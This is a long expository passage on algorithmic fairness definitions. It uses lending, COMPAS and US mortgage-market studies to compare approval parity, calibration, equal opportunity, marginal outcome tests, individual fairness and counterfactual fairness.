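Both sides had therefore described the software correctly, but the unequal errors can still cause harm, even with the company's explanation for them. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy that gives people rated higher-risk a longer penalty. If that penalty were one year longer, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

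### What the definitions cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each definition would cost a lender, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They compared four groups, Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed the lender makes money on a borrower only if the chance of repayment is above 82%, which corresponds to a common cutoff score of 620.

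They then calculated the most profitable rule under each definition. The table compares their results with the highest profit the lender in the running example could make.

| Rule | Credit-score study, share of maximum profit | Running example, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% | $240,000 |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% | $240,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | about $187,000 |
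| Equalized odds | 80.2% | about $162,000 |
| Approval parity | 69.8% | $160,000 |

Among people who would not default, a single cutoff made it much harder for Black applicants to qualify than for white or Asian applicants. Approval parity reversed this difference. Equal opportunity removed it and cost less than a quarter as much as approval parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people, and this definition requires the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. The lender also has to make some decisions by lottery, giving applicants who score between two cutoffs a fixed probability of approval.

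Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives lenders the right incentive. A lender with poor information about a minority group ordinarily refuses the group's members, who go without loans. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, the lender loses money until it learns to predict better. But the running example shows that a lender can shift some of the burden to other applicants. Its cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse a third of A's high-rated applicants at random, which lowers the approval rate among A's repayers to 60% without helping anyone in B.

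The percentages come from a model of a lender, not from a real lender's accounts, and they depend on which defaults are counted. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a particular new loan. The researchers chose the broader outcome because it makes the fairness definitions easier to tell apart. Setting separate cutoffs by race would also be disparate treatment under US law.

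Hardt and colleagues also prove that these tests can't identify the cause of a gap. In one imagined case, race affects the chance of repayment, and the best score combines financial behaviour with race or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In another, repayment depends only on income, which differs by race, and the best score is income. Many people would call the first score racial profiling and the second reasonable. The researchers chose the numbers so that race, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only these three variables, including every definition discussed so far, must therefore give the same result for both scores. For this reason, the researchers treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, and they don't treat a pass as proof of fairness.

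### Is either definition a moral requirement?

A group's error rates depend on who belongs to it as well as on how a system treats them. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats an example by Grant in which professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10%. Suppose a tool flags every professional and no amateurs, regardless of group. In a group where 83% reoffend, it wrongly flags 53% of the people who don't reoffend and misses 1% of those who do. In a group where 17% reoffend, it wrongly flags 1% of the people who don't and misses 53% of those who do.

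The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that unequal error rates needn't be unfair even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who are each given a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, 10 people in each room get heads.

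Of the ten people in each room who get tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three in A and four in B. Of the ten who get heads, it wrongly predicts tails for one in A and four in B. Predictive parity also fails, because 75% of the people predicted to get heads do so in A, compared with 60% in B. Approval parity fails too, because the algorithm predicts heads for 12 people in A and ten in B. But the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence about each person, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Of the 11 criteria he examines, only calibration can't fail in this setting. He concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness, though violating them may still be evidence of unfairness.

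Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's case is unlike most real predictions. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but nobody can observe a defendant's next two years more than once. Developers therefore estimate a person's risk from what happened to similar people. Viganò and colleagues imagine a car insurer choosing between two models, one that sets a driver's premium from her own record and one that uses the accidents of other people of her age and sex. They argue that using the second model needs a justification because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh that claim. Part of the justification might be that the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and equalized odds could be a way to ensure this.

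This reply shows only that equalized odds could be a requirement for predictions about people. It also has less force against a second version of Hedden's argument, which doesn't involve coins. He takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts something like loan defaults from ordinary features, and randomly assigns the people to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm can hardly be unfair to anyone because of a room assignment it doesn't use. Hedden accepts that race and sex are different from rooms, since they affect people's lives and the features that an algorithm uses. His argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but leaves open whether they are unfair in a particular case such as COMPAS.

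Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about a person whatever group they belong to. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people belong to many groups at once, so calibration between two of them can't ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that among people rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

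Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30% of the time. A calibrated score must therefore depend on the room. If he had to choose, Hedden would keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore the group.

Other writers doubt that fairness always requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that it does in some contexts but not in others, and says the same of equal error rates. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people don't assume an uncalibrated judgment in ordinary hiring is unfairly biased, and sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

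Calibration alone doesn't make a score fair. Suppose the lender discards its ratings for group B and gives every member a score of 0.6. Since 60% of them repay, the score is calibrated. But if the lender requires a score above 0.7, it would refuse all 1,000 of them, including the 400 it had rated "high". An auditor who checked only calibration would miss this, while a test of equal opportunity would reveal it. Sharad Goel, who studies algorithmic decisions, argues in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration gives little guarantee of equitable decisions, but that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. He would usually prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike.

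The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a different use of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive accuracy concerns what someone should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. A judge who accepts that a risk score is accurate must still decide how many harmless people to detain to stop one who would reoffend. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the trade-off between the two errors appears to disadvantage Black defendants.

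The ratio can be misleading because it also depends on the mix of people in each group. In Hedden's rooms it is 3 in A and 1 in B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff for everyone. The lender also uses a single cutoff, but its approval rate among defaulters divided by its refusal rate among repayers is 4 in A and 0.25 in B. Hellman treats unequal ratios only as an important reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves, and these examples don't refute that weaker claim.

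She adds that more accurate predictions would reduce the unfairness. Suppose rent-payment records let the lender split B's 600 low-rated applicants into a group of 200, of whom 90% repay, and a group of 400, of whom 15% repay. Approving the 200 would raise the approval rate among B's repayers from 60% to 90%, the same as in A, and add $40,000 to the lender's profit. Predictive parity would still hold, but the lender would approve 15% of B's defaulters and 40% of A's, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

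## One mortgage market judged by six definitions

Most studies of mortgage discrimination look at a single outcome, such as denials or defaults. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, applied six definitions of fairness to the same market and got conflicting results. Three of the four researchers work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which published the study as a preliminary working paper in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

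The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to report nearly every mortgage application, along with the applicant's race and the lender's decision. The researchers used a confidential version of these records. They kept only applications for a property's main mortgage that a lender had approved or denied, which left 211.8 million from 2004 to 2023. Of these, 160.2 million came from non-Hispanic white applicants and 19.1 million from Black applicants.

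The records don't show who repaid, so the researchers matched approved loans to data from the companies that collect mortgage payments, using details such as the date, the amount and the property's ZIP code. This gave them 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. They counted a borrower who fell at least 90 days behind within two years as having defaulted.

### Gaps in denials and defaults

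Approval parity fails in every state because lenders denied Black applicants more often than white applicants. The national gap changed little until 2016 and then narrowed. In recent years the ratio of Black to white approval rates has stayed above 0.8, so the market as a whole would now pass the four-fifths rule despite the remaining gap.

Black and white applicants also differed in ways that matter to a lender. From 2018 onwards, the median credit score was 678 among Black applicants and 739 among white applicants. The median Black applicant wanted to borrow 80% of the property's value, compared with 75% for the median white applicant.

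Predictive parity fails too. In the matched data, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers defaulted. The gap ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points over the period and grew sharply during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic in 2020.

It is unclear whom this second violation disadvantages. The economist Gary Becker argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those they approved would repay unusually well. By this reasoning, known as the outcome test, the higher default rate among Black borrowers suggests that lenders held Black applicants to a lower standard. But Elzayn and colleagues count the same gap as a worse outcome for Black borrowers, who disproportionately bear the costs of default.

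### Why average default rates can mislead

A group's default rate is an average over safe and risky borrowers, so the lender's cutoff can't be inferred from it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender approves everyone above 90%, regardless of race, 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers will repay. Under the outcome test, the lender would wrongly appear to hold Black applicants to a higher standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes borrowers who were never close to the margin between approval and denial.

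Equal default rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose a lender requires at least a 70% chance of repayment from group A and at least an 80% chance from group B. Half of A's approved borrowers have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 75% chance, while all of B's approved borrowers have an 85% chance. Then 85% of borrowers repay in both groups and predictive parity holds, even though the lender would approve an applicant with a 75% chance from A and refuse one from B.

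Looking at decision rates as well doesn't always help. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes a hypothetical police force that searches 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and finds contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers might be searching red drivers when the chance of contraband is above 30% and blue drivers only when it is above 35%, which would disadvantage red drivers. But if guilty blue drivers are easier to tell from innocent ones, the same four figures also fit cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would mean the police are discriminating against blue drivers.

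*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives a condition that rules out such cases. One group's share among applicants with the same chance of repayment must either only rise or only fall as that chance increases. Under this condition, if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender must be holding that group to a higher cutoff.

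To see why, suppose B is the riskier group. If the lender applied the same cutoff to both groups, or a lower one to B, B's borrowers would repay no more often than A's, so a higher repayment rate in B means B faced a higher cutoff. If B is instead the safer group, the same cutoff or a lower one would give it at least as high an approval rate as A, so a lower approval rate means a higher cutoff. B has both a higher repayment rate and a lower approval rate, so an auditor can conclude that it faced a higher cutoff without knowing which group is riskier.

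Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data from lending, law schools, courts and policing. But their result doesn't settle the mortgage case. Black applicants had a lower approval rate, which suggests discrimination against them, but also a lower repayment rate, which suggests the opposite.

### Finding the borrowers on the margin

The marginal outcome test avoids infra-marginality by comparing only "marginal" borrowers, those who only just got a loan. It requires P(default | marginal, A) = P(default | marginal, B). *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which applies the idea to LinkedIn, explains that the outcomes of the least qualified people accepted reflect the standard their group had to meet, however well qualified everyone else was. In the example with cutoffs of 70% and 80%, marginal borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying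 in A and an 85% chance in B, so the test detects the double standard.

These borrowers are hard to identify. A middling credit score isn't enough, because Black borrowers in the mortgage data defaulted more often than white borrowers at every score. A more elaborate model of default that ignored race also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to two lenders and received one approval and one denial, since they are presumably close to the cutoff for approval.

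About 22% of Americans seeking a mortgage apply for more than one, but the federal records contain no names or other personal identifiers. To link applications from the same person, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025, *Precision Without Labels*) first sorted 65.5 million applications from 2018 to 2023 into sets that matched on nine characteristics, including the census tract, the purpose of the loan, and the applicant's race, sex and age. Within each set, they used an algorithm to group applications with similar dates, incomes, loan amounts, credit scores and ratios of loan to property value.

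The researchers also needed to know how often the algorithm had paired applications from two different people. Nobody can take out two main mortgages on the same property, so a pair of applications that led to two loans must come from two people. If 80% of all applications lead to a loan, two applications from different people who decide independently would both lead to loans 64% of the time. If only 3.2% of the algorithm's pairs led to two loans, at most about 3.2/64, or 5%, of the pairs would be mistaken. The researchers used this reasoning to choose among 96 versions of the algorithm. Their preferred version found 314,344 pairs, and they estimate that in 92.3% of them both applications came from the same person.

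Marginal Black borrowers defaulted more often than marginal white borrowers in all but one of the 29 states with enough data to compare. Taken at face value, this means lenders applied slightly lower standards to Black applicants, perhaps because of programmes to increase minority lending. The researchers also suggest that lenders may rely on models that underestimate the risk of Black applicants, as the researchers' own race-blind model did. Lenders may also care about a loan's profitability, which depends on more than the risk of default.

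Another possibility is that the borrowers in these pairs are not all exactly on the margin. The researchers' proof that a risk-based market would pass the test assumes that every lender uses the same cutoff. Suppose one lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, another requires 80%, and both ignore race. An applicant between those figures who applies to both will get one approval and one denial. If the Black applicants in this range are mostly near 70% and the white applicants mostly near 80%, the Black borrowers will default more often even though each lender applies the same cutoff to both groups, which is infra-marginality again within a narrower range of borrowers.

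The paired applications also differ slightly. Compared with people whose first application succeeded, those whose first application failed tended to report a higher income on the second and ask for a slightly smaller loan. A second lender may therefore have approved some of them because their application had improved. The pairs contain only about 1% of all applications, so they may not be representative, according to the companion paper.

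### What repeat applicants reveal about refusals

Data on repeat applicants partly solve the problem of selective labels, since someone refused by one lender may have borrowed from another. Among repeat applicants who eventually got a loan, Elzayn and colleagues measured the share who had been approved every time they applied.

Among borrowers who did not default, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely than white borrowers to have had every application approved, so equal opportunity fails. Among those who defaulted, around 15% of each group had every application approved, although the share was slightly lower for Black borrowers. The study calls equality among defaulters "equality of goodwill", and it has held approximately since 2019. Equalized odds still fails because of the gap among non-defaulters. Lenders treated Black non-defaulters much more like white defaulters than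 like white non-defaulters.

The 6-point gap is the study's most direct evidence that reliable Black borrowers had a harder time getting credit. But the comparison covers only people who eventually found a lender, so it leaves out those who would have repaid but whom every lender refused. They have the strongest complaint under equal opportunity. The gap among all applicants could be larger or smaller.

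### Conditional parity and the choice of controls

Conditional parity requires groups A and B to have equal approval rates among applicants with the same listed characteristics. In symbols, P(approve | x, A) = P(approve | x, B) for every combination x of those characteristics. The lender satisfies this definition if the list includes the lender's rating, because it approves everyone rated "high" and refuses everyone rated "low". If the list is empty, conditional parity is the same as approval parity, and the lender fails by 40 percentage points.

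The result therefore depends largely on which characteristics are listed. A lender that bases its decisions entirely on those characteristics will always pass, whatever they are.

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the gap in denials between Black and white applicants using several lists of variables. The shortest contained the applicant's income, the loan's size and purpose, and whether there was a co-applicant. Longer lists added the credit score, the length of the loan, the applicant's debts relative to income, and the loan relative to the property's value. Another added the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, software that assesses mortgage applications with a statistical model of default. They also tried adding the county.

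They also varied the form of the calculation. The simplest version assumed a straight-line relationship between each characteristic and the chance of denial, while another split each characteristic into 20 ranges and estimated a separate effect for each range. The most flexible version used machine learning to predict each applicant's chance of denial as a Black applicant and as a white applicant, then averaged the differences.

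Every version showed that lenders denied Black applicants more often, but the largest gap was more than six times the smallest. Longer lists and more flexible calculations generally gave smaller gaps. Lenders may have been responding to legitimate risk factors that the shorter lists missed, or the longer lists may have included characteristics that an auditor shouldn't have held constant.

Statisticians call the first problem omitted-variable bias. If lenders consider an applicant's payment history but the auditor's data don't include it, any difference in payment history between the groups will look like discrimination. In the running example, an auditor who couldn't see the ratings would have this problem.

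The opposite problem is included-variable bias. Suppose the same lender approves only high-rated applicants who have a high school diploma, although a diploma makes no difference to whether a high-rated person repays. If 90% of A's high-rated applicants and 50% of B's have one, the lender approves 720 people from A and 200 from B. An auditor who compares people with the same rating and diploma status will find no gap, but one who compares people only by rating will find that the lender approves 90% of A's high-rated applicants and 50% of B's, although all of them are equally likely to repay.

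This resembles the diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Jung and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who pointed out that controlling for education in that case would have hidden what the court was examining. They also give the example of redlining, where an analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

Elzayn and colleagues have the same worry about their county control, which reduced the gap further. Similarly, an auditor should probably control for the underwriting software's recommendation if it reflects only default risk, but doing so would hide any penalty the software gives Black applicants for something irrelevant to repayment.

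Ayres's answer depends on what the auditor wants to prove. To show that a lender used race in its decisions, the auditor should control for every factor that plausibly affected those decisions, even a diploma requirement that serves no business purpose. To show that a policy had an unjustified effect, the auditor should control only for characteristics with a plausible business justification. A lender could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

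Jung and colleagues propose controlling for risk alone. The auditor first estimates each person's chance of repaying from all available information, including race. The auditor then compares approval rates among people with the same estimate. In the diploma example, every high-rated applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, so the auditor would find the gap between the 90% and 50% approval rates. Finally, the auditor calculates how much the result could change if relevant information were missing.

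Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The differences were much larger than those from a standard analysis that controlled for every available characteristic, which suggests that some of those controls hid part of the disparity.

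For mortgages, an auditor estimating risk would have to work around selective labels. The method also requires agreement on what the lender is trying to predict. If default is the wrong outcome, or if lenders legitimately care about other things, people with the same risk of default may not be comparable.

Other studies of mortgage lending disagree about how much of the gap remains after reasonable controls. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that observable risk factors explained most of the gap in denials between minority and white applicants. They attribute at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points to risk factors they couldn't observe. But Hurtado and Sakong, in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found gaps in access between minority borrowers and otherwise identical white borrowers even when the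 same loan officer handled both.

*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes Evidence from U.S. Mortgage Lending*, by Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, gives a reason to doubt that unobserved risk explains the whole gap in approvals. Black applicants' unexplained disadvantage was 2.4 percentage points at the start of the month and shrank to zero by the end. Applications arrive evenly through the month, so unobserved risk could explain this pattern only if Black applicants became less risky as the month went on, in ways the data don't show. It seems more likely that lenders use their discretion differently as the month ends.

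### Comparing the market with a purely risk-based lender

The study's last definition, representativeness, compares each group's share of the applicants lenders approved with its share of the same number of applicants chosen for having the lowest predicted risk of default. In the running example, the new rule approves the 1,200 safest applicants, a third of whom belong to B, so representativeness holds. If the lender instead approved 600 people from each group, B would make up half of those approved and be over-represented by 17 percentage points.

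By this measure, Black applicants were slightly over-represented among approved mortgage applicants. The figure depends on the model used to predict default. When the researchers removed race from the model, it predicted less risk for Black applicants and the over-representation shrank. Selective labels also make the model's predictions for refused applicants less certain.

The researchers then asked which definitions a hypothetical, purely risk-based lender would satisfy. This lender predicts default accurately, sometimes using information that the auditor can't see. It approves everyone below a single risk cutoff, refuses everyone above it, and decides at random for anyone exactly on it. The table compares its results with those of the real market.

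| Definition | Black applicants compared with white applicants | Risk-based lender | Real market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval parity | denied more often | violated | violated |
| Predictive parity | defaulted more often once approved | violated | violated |
| Marginal outcome test | defaulted more often at the margin | satisfied | violated |
| Equal opportunity | non-defaulters less likely to have had every application approved | violated | violated |
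| Equality among defaulters | about equally likely to have had every application approved | violated | satisfied |
| Conditional parity | denied more often after controls | violated | violated |
| Representativeness | slightly over-represented among those approved | violated | violated |

An example from the study's appendix shows how a lender that ignores race can violate so many definitions. Suppose two groups have 900 applicants each. In the first, 300 people have no risk of default and 600 have a one-in-three risk. In the second, 150 have no risk, 450 have a one-in-three risk and 300 have a two-in-three risk. The lender sets its cutoff at a one-in-three risk. It approves everyone with no risk and a random half of those at the cutoff.

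The lender approves 67% of the first group and 42% of the second. Of those approved, 17% default in the first group and 20% in the second. The lender refuses 29% of the first group's non-defaulters and 45% of the second's. (The appendix gives the 29% figure as 1/7 instead of 2/7, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.) It also approves 50% of the first group's defaulters but only 21% of the second's. The groups look alike only at the margin, where one in three borrowers in each group defaults.

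Conditional parity and representativeness can fail for a different reason. The lender may know something relevant about the applicants that the auditor doesn't, such as their savings. Two people who look the same to the auditor can then have different risks.

Most of the violations in the real market are therefore weak evidence that lenders took race into account, because a lender that considered only risk would probably produce them too. The researchers still conclude that the market is inconsistent with such a lender, because the two differ in two rows of the table. The row on defaulters adds little support, since "violated" there means only that a risk-based lender generally won't treat defaulters equally, though it could by coincidence. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the marginal outcome test, where the difference favours Black applicants but could also come from inaccurate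 predictions or from lenders with different cutoffs.

Whether a state looks fair also depends on the definition. Across 40 states, those with larger gaps in denials tended to have especially high default rates among marginal Black borrowers compared with marginal white borrowers. The states that look harshest towards Black applicants by approval parity therefore tend to look most lenient by the marginal outcome test. No state ranked among the ten best or the ten worst on all six definitions. But Missouri did worse than ten other states on all six, so some comparisons don't depend on the definition.

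Elzayn and colleagues say they can't determine whether unfair decisions by lenders caused the disparities, and that a study using only one definition may mislead. All six definitions compare groups, so they don't test whether lenders treated individuals consistently. The study also covers only approvals and denials, so it would miss a lender that approved Black and white applicants equally often but charged them different interest rates or gave white applicants more help with their paperwork. The researchers cite evidence that minority applicants may get less help and that lenders may discourage some minority borrowers from applying.

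## Ignoring group membership, treating similar people alike, and counterfactual fairness

Three other definitions concern how a lender reaches a decision about one person, unlike the six in the mortgage study. Unawareness requires the lender to ignore the person's group, and individual fairness requires the lender to treat similar people alike. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group.

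### Unawareness and proxies

A system satisfies unawareness if it doesn't use the protected trait as an input, which an auditor can check by reading the list of inputs. The definition is weak because other features, called proxies, can carry information about the group. A neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, as in redlining. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this "redundant encoding" and points out that it can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has noticed it. The paper cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own preference from his profile would do little to hide it.

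Many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose the lender in the running example has no ratings, only 11 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they shop at a certain store. Each fact is true of 70% of group A and 30% of group B, independently of the others, and has no connection with repayment except through group. Since 80% of A and 60% of B repay, an accurate model would give a repayment probability above 0.7, the lender's cutoff, to exactly those applicants for whom at least six of the facts are true. The lender would therefore approve 92% of A and 8% of B. A model given only each person's group would approve everyone in A and nobody in B, so deleting the group column changes little.

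A flexible model can also find combinations of features that reveal group membership, which a lender would miss if it reviewed possible proxies one at a time. Suppose half of each group shops at a certain store and half lives in a certain district. If members of A do both or neither, and members of B do exactly one, then neither fact alone helps identify a person's group, but together they determine it. The model can learn this combination without being told to look for the group, because training favours any pattern that predicts the label, and group membership predicts repayment when base rates differ. In the original loan table, however, group adds no information about repayment once the rating is known, so a model with the rating would gain nothing from a proxy.

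Ignoring differences between groups can also hurt the people a law is meant to protect. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) describes preliminary results from a study of 20,000 low-income people with a bank in the Dominican Republic. A model trained only on women gave 93% of the women more credit than a model trained on both sexes did. One of the researchers explained that women repaid more often, a difference the combined model averaged away. But the combined model also used gender, so the result is better evidence against pooling the data than against ignoring gender. US law forbids lenders from using separate models for men and women. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst warned that allowing them would also help bad actors discriminate.

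### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should instead treat similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of each possible outcome for person x, and let d(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how different x and y are for the purpose of the decision. For every pair of people, the system must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

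An ordinary cutoff will usually violate this condition. If a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.7, an applicant with 0.71 is certain to get a loan and a nearly identical applicant with 0.69 is certain not to. To comply, the lender would have to use a lottery for people in the middle, with their chance of approval rising gradually with their score.

In the running example, suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. High-rated applicants (0.9) and low-rated ones (0.4) are then 0.5 apart. The new rule violates individual fairness because their chances of approval differ by 100 percentage points. The lender could comply by approving everyone rated high and a random half of those rated low. Its profit would fall from $240,000 to $120,000, and it would approve 90% of A and 70% of B. Individual fairness therefore doesn't ensure approval parity, but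 it does stop a lender from choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, because any two high-rated applicants must have the same chance of approval.

How strict this definition is depends on the measure d. The lender must treat all applicants identically if d places every pair at distance 0, but can treat them however it likes if every pair is at distance 1. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it.

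In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) measures the distance between two applicants by averaging their differences in education and job experience, each divided by the largest difference in the data. If experience varies by up to 20 years, two equally educated people whose experience differs by ten years are 0.25 apart. An employer could then give the less experienced one a chance of being hired that is up to 25 percentage points lower. The formula can't establish that this measure is fair, and anyone who thinks that years spent raising children shouldn't count against an applicant would reject it.

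A similar dispute could arise over the loans. One measure might compare applicants' scores, while another compares their ranks within their own group, on the theory that past exclusion lowered B's scores. The median member of A has a high score and the median member of B has a low one, so they are far apart by the first measure and identical by the second. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments, and mention colleges that add points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

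### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. Let G be the person's group, X the other recorded features, U the background factors that group doesn't affect, and Ŷ the prediction. Ŷ(G←g′) is the prediction the person would have received in group g′, with U unchanged but with X allowed to change as a result. A system is counterfactually fair if

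P(Ŷ(G←g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every prediction y and every other group g′. Both sides concern the same people, those who have features x and actually belong to g.

The calculation requires a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing what affects what and an equation for each affected variable. In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents from the colour of a driver's car:

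race (G) → red car (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

To put invented numbers on this, let X = G + U and Y = U, where X measures how red the car is and Y is the driver's accident rate relative to the average. Half of the drivers have G = 1 and half have G = 0, while U has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from the car alone is 0.8 × (X − 0.5). Consider a driver with G = 1 and X = 2:

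1. Infer the background factor from the record, which gives U = 2 − 1 = 1.
2. Change G from 1 to 0 and keep U at 1.
3. Recalculate the car's colour, which gives X = 0 + 1 = 1.

The prediction falls from 1.2 to 0.4, so it isn't counterfactually fair. If the insurer uses both car and race, the best prediction is X − G, which equals U and is 1 in both cases. Ignoring race makes the prediction unfair because the insurer needs race to cancel out its effect on the choice of car. In US lending, using race this way would be disparate treatment.

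This simple correction works because race doesn't affect accidents in the diagram. When group membership does affect the outcome, Kusner and colleagues recommend predicting from estimates of U, or from features that group membership doesn't affect. For example, suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire some members of B, who then default on their loans because they have no job. A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalized odds but not counterfactual fairness, because those people would have repaid if they had been members of A.

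The researchers tested their method on a survey of 21,790 US law students by predicting first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used every variable, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. Two models designed to be counterfactually fair had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. This loss of accuracy seems modest, though the researchers believe the grades are biased, which makes accuracy in predicting them a questionable standard.

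More seriously, the result depends on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable generally couldn't show which set is right. Two auditors using different equations could therefore disagree about whether the same system is fair.

Leininger, Rittel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and transform the data to approximate a world in which the protected trait has no effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world, so predictive parity and equalized odds no longer conflict. But in the running example, a lender using this method would have to assume that injustice explains the whole gap between 80% and 60%, and its actual borrowers would still default at real-world rates.

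### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

US courts often use a counterfactual test for discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination at work, in which the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual approach rests on a mistaken view of race. She holds that slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories over centuries, and that a person's race affects how others interpret their other characteristics. Changing only a person's skin colour or name therefore changes a sign of their race, but not their race itself. This objection differs from the more familiar one that no experimenter can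 assign a person a race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams. In their example, Berkeley's graduate programs in the 1970s accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. Separating the two effects requires modularity, meaning that changing one causal link leaves the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If women's association with certain fields is one of these, a researcher can't remove it and still be studying the same category.

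This objection applies most directly to tests that hold everything else fixed. Counterfactual fairness lets other features change along with race, but it still requires separating a person's group from background factors that wouldn't change with it. It is hard to say what a borrower's financial habits would have been if she had grown up as a member of another race.

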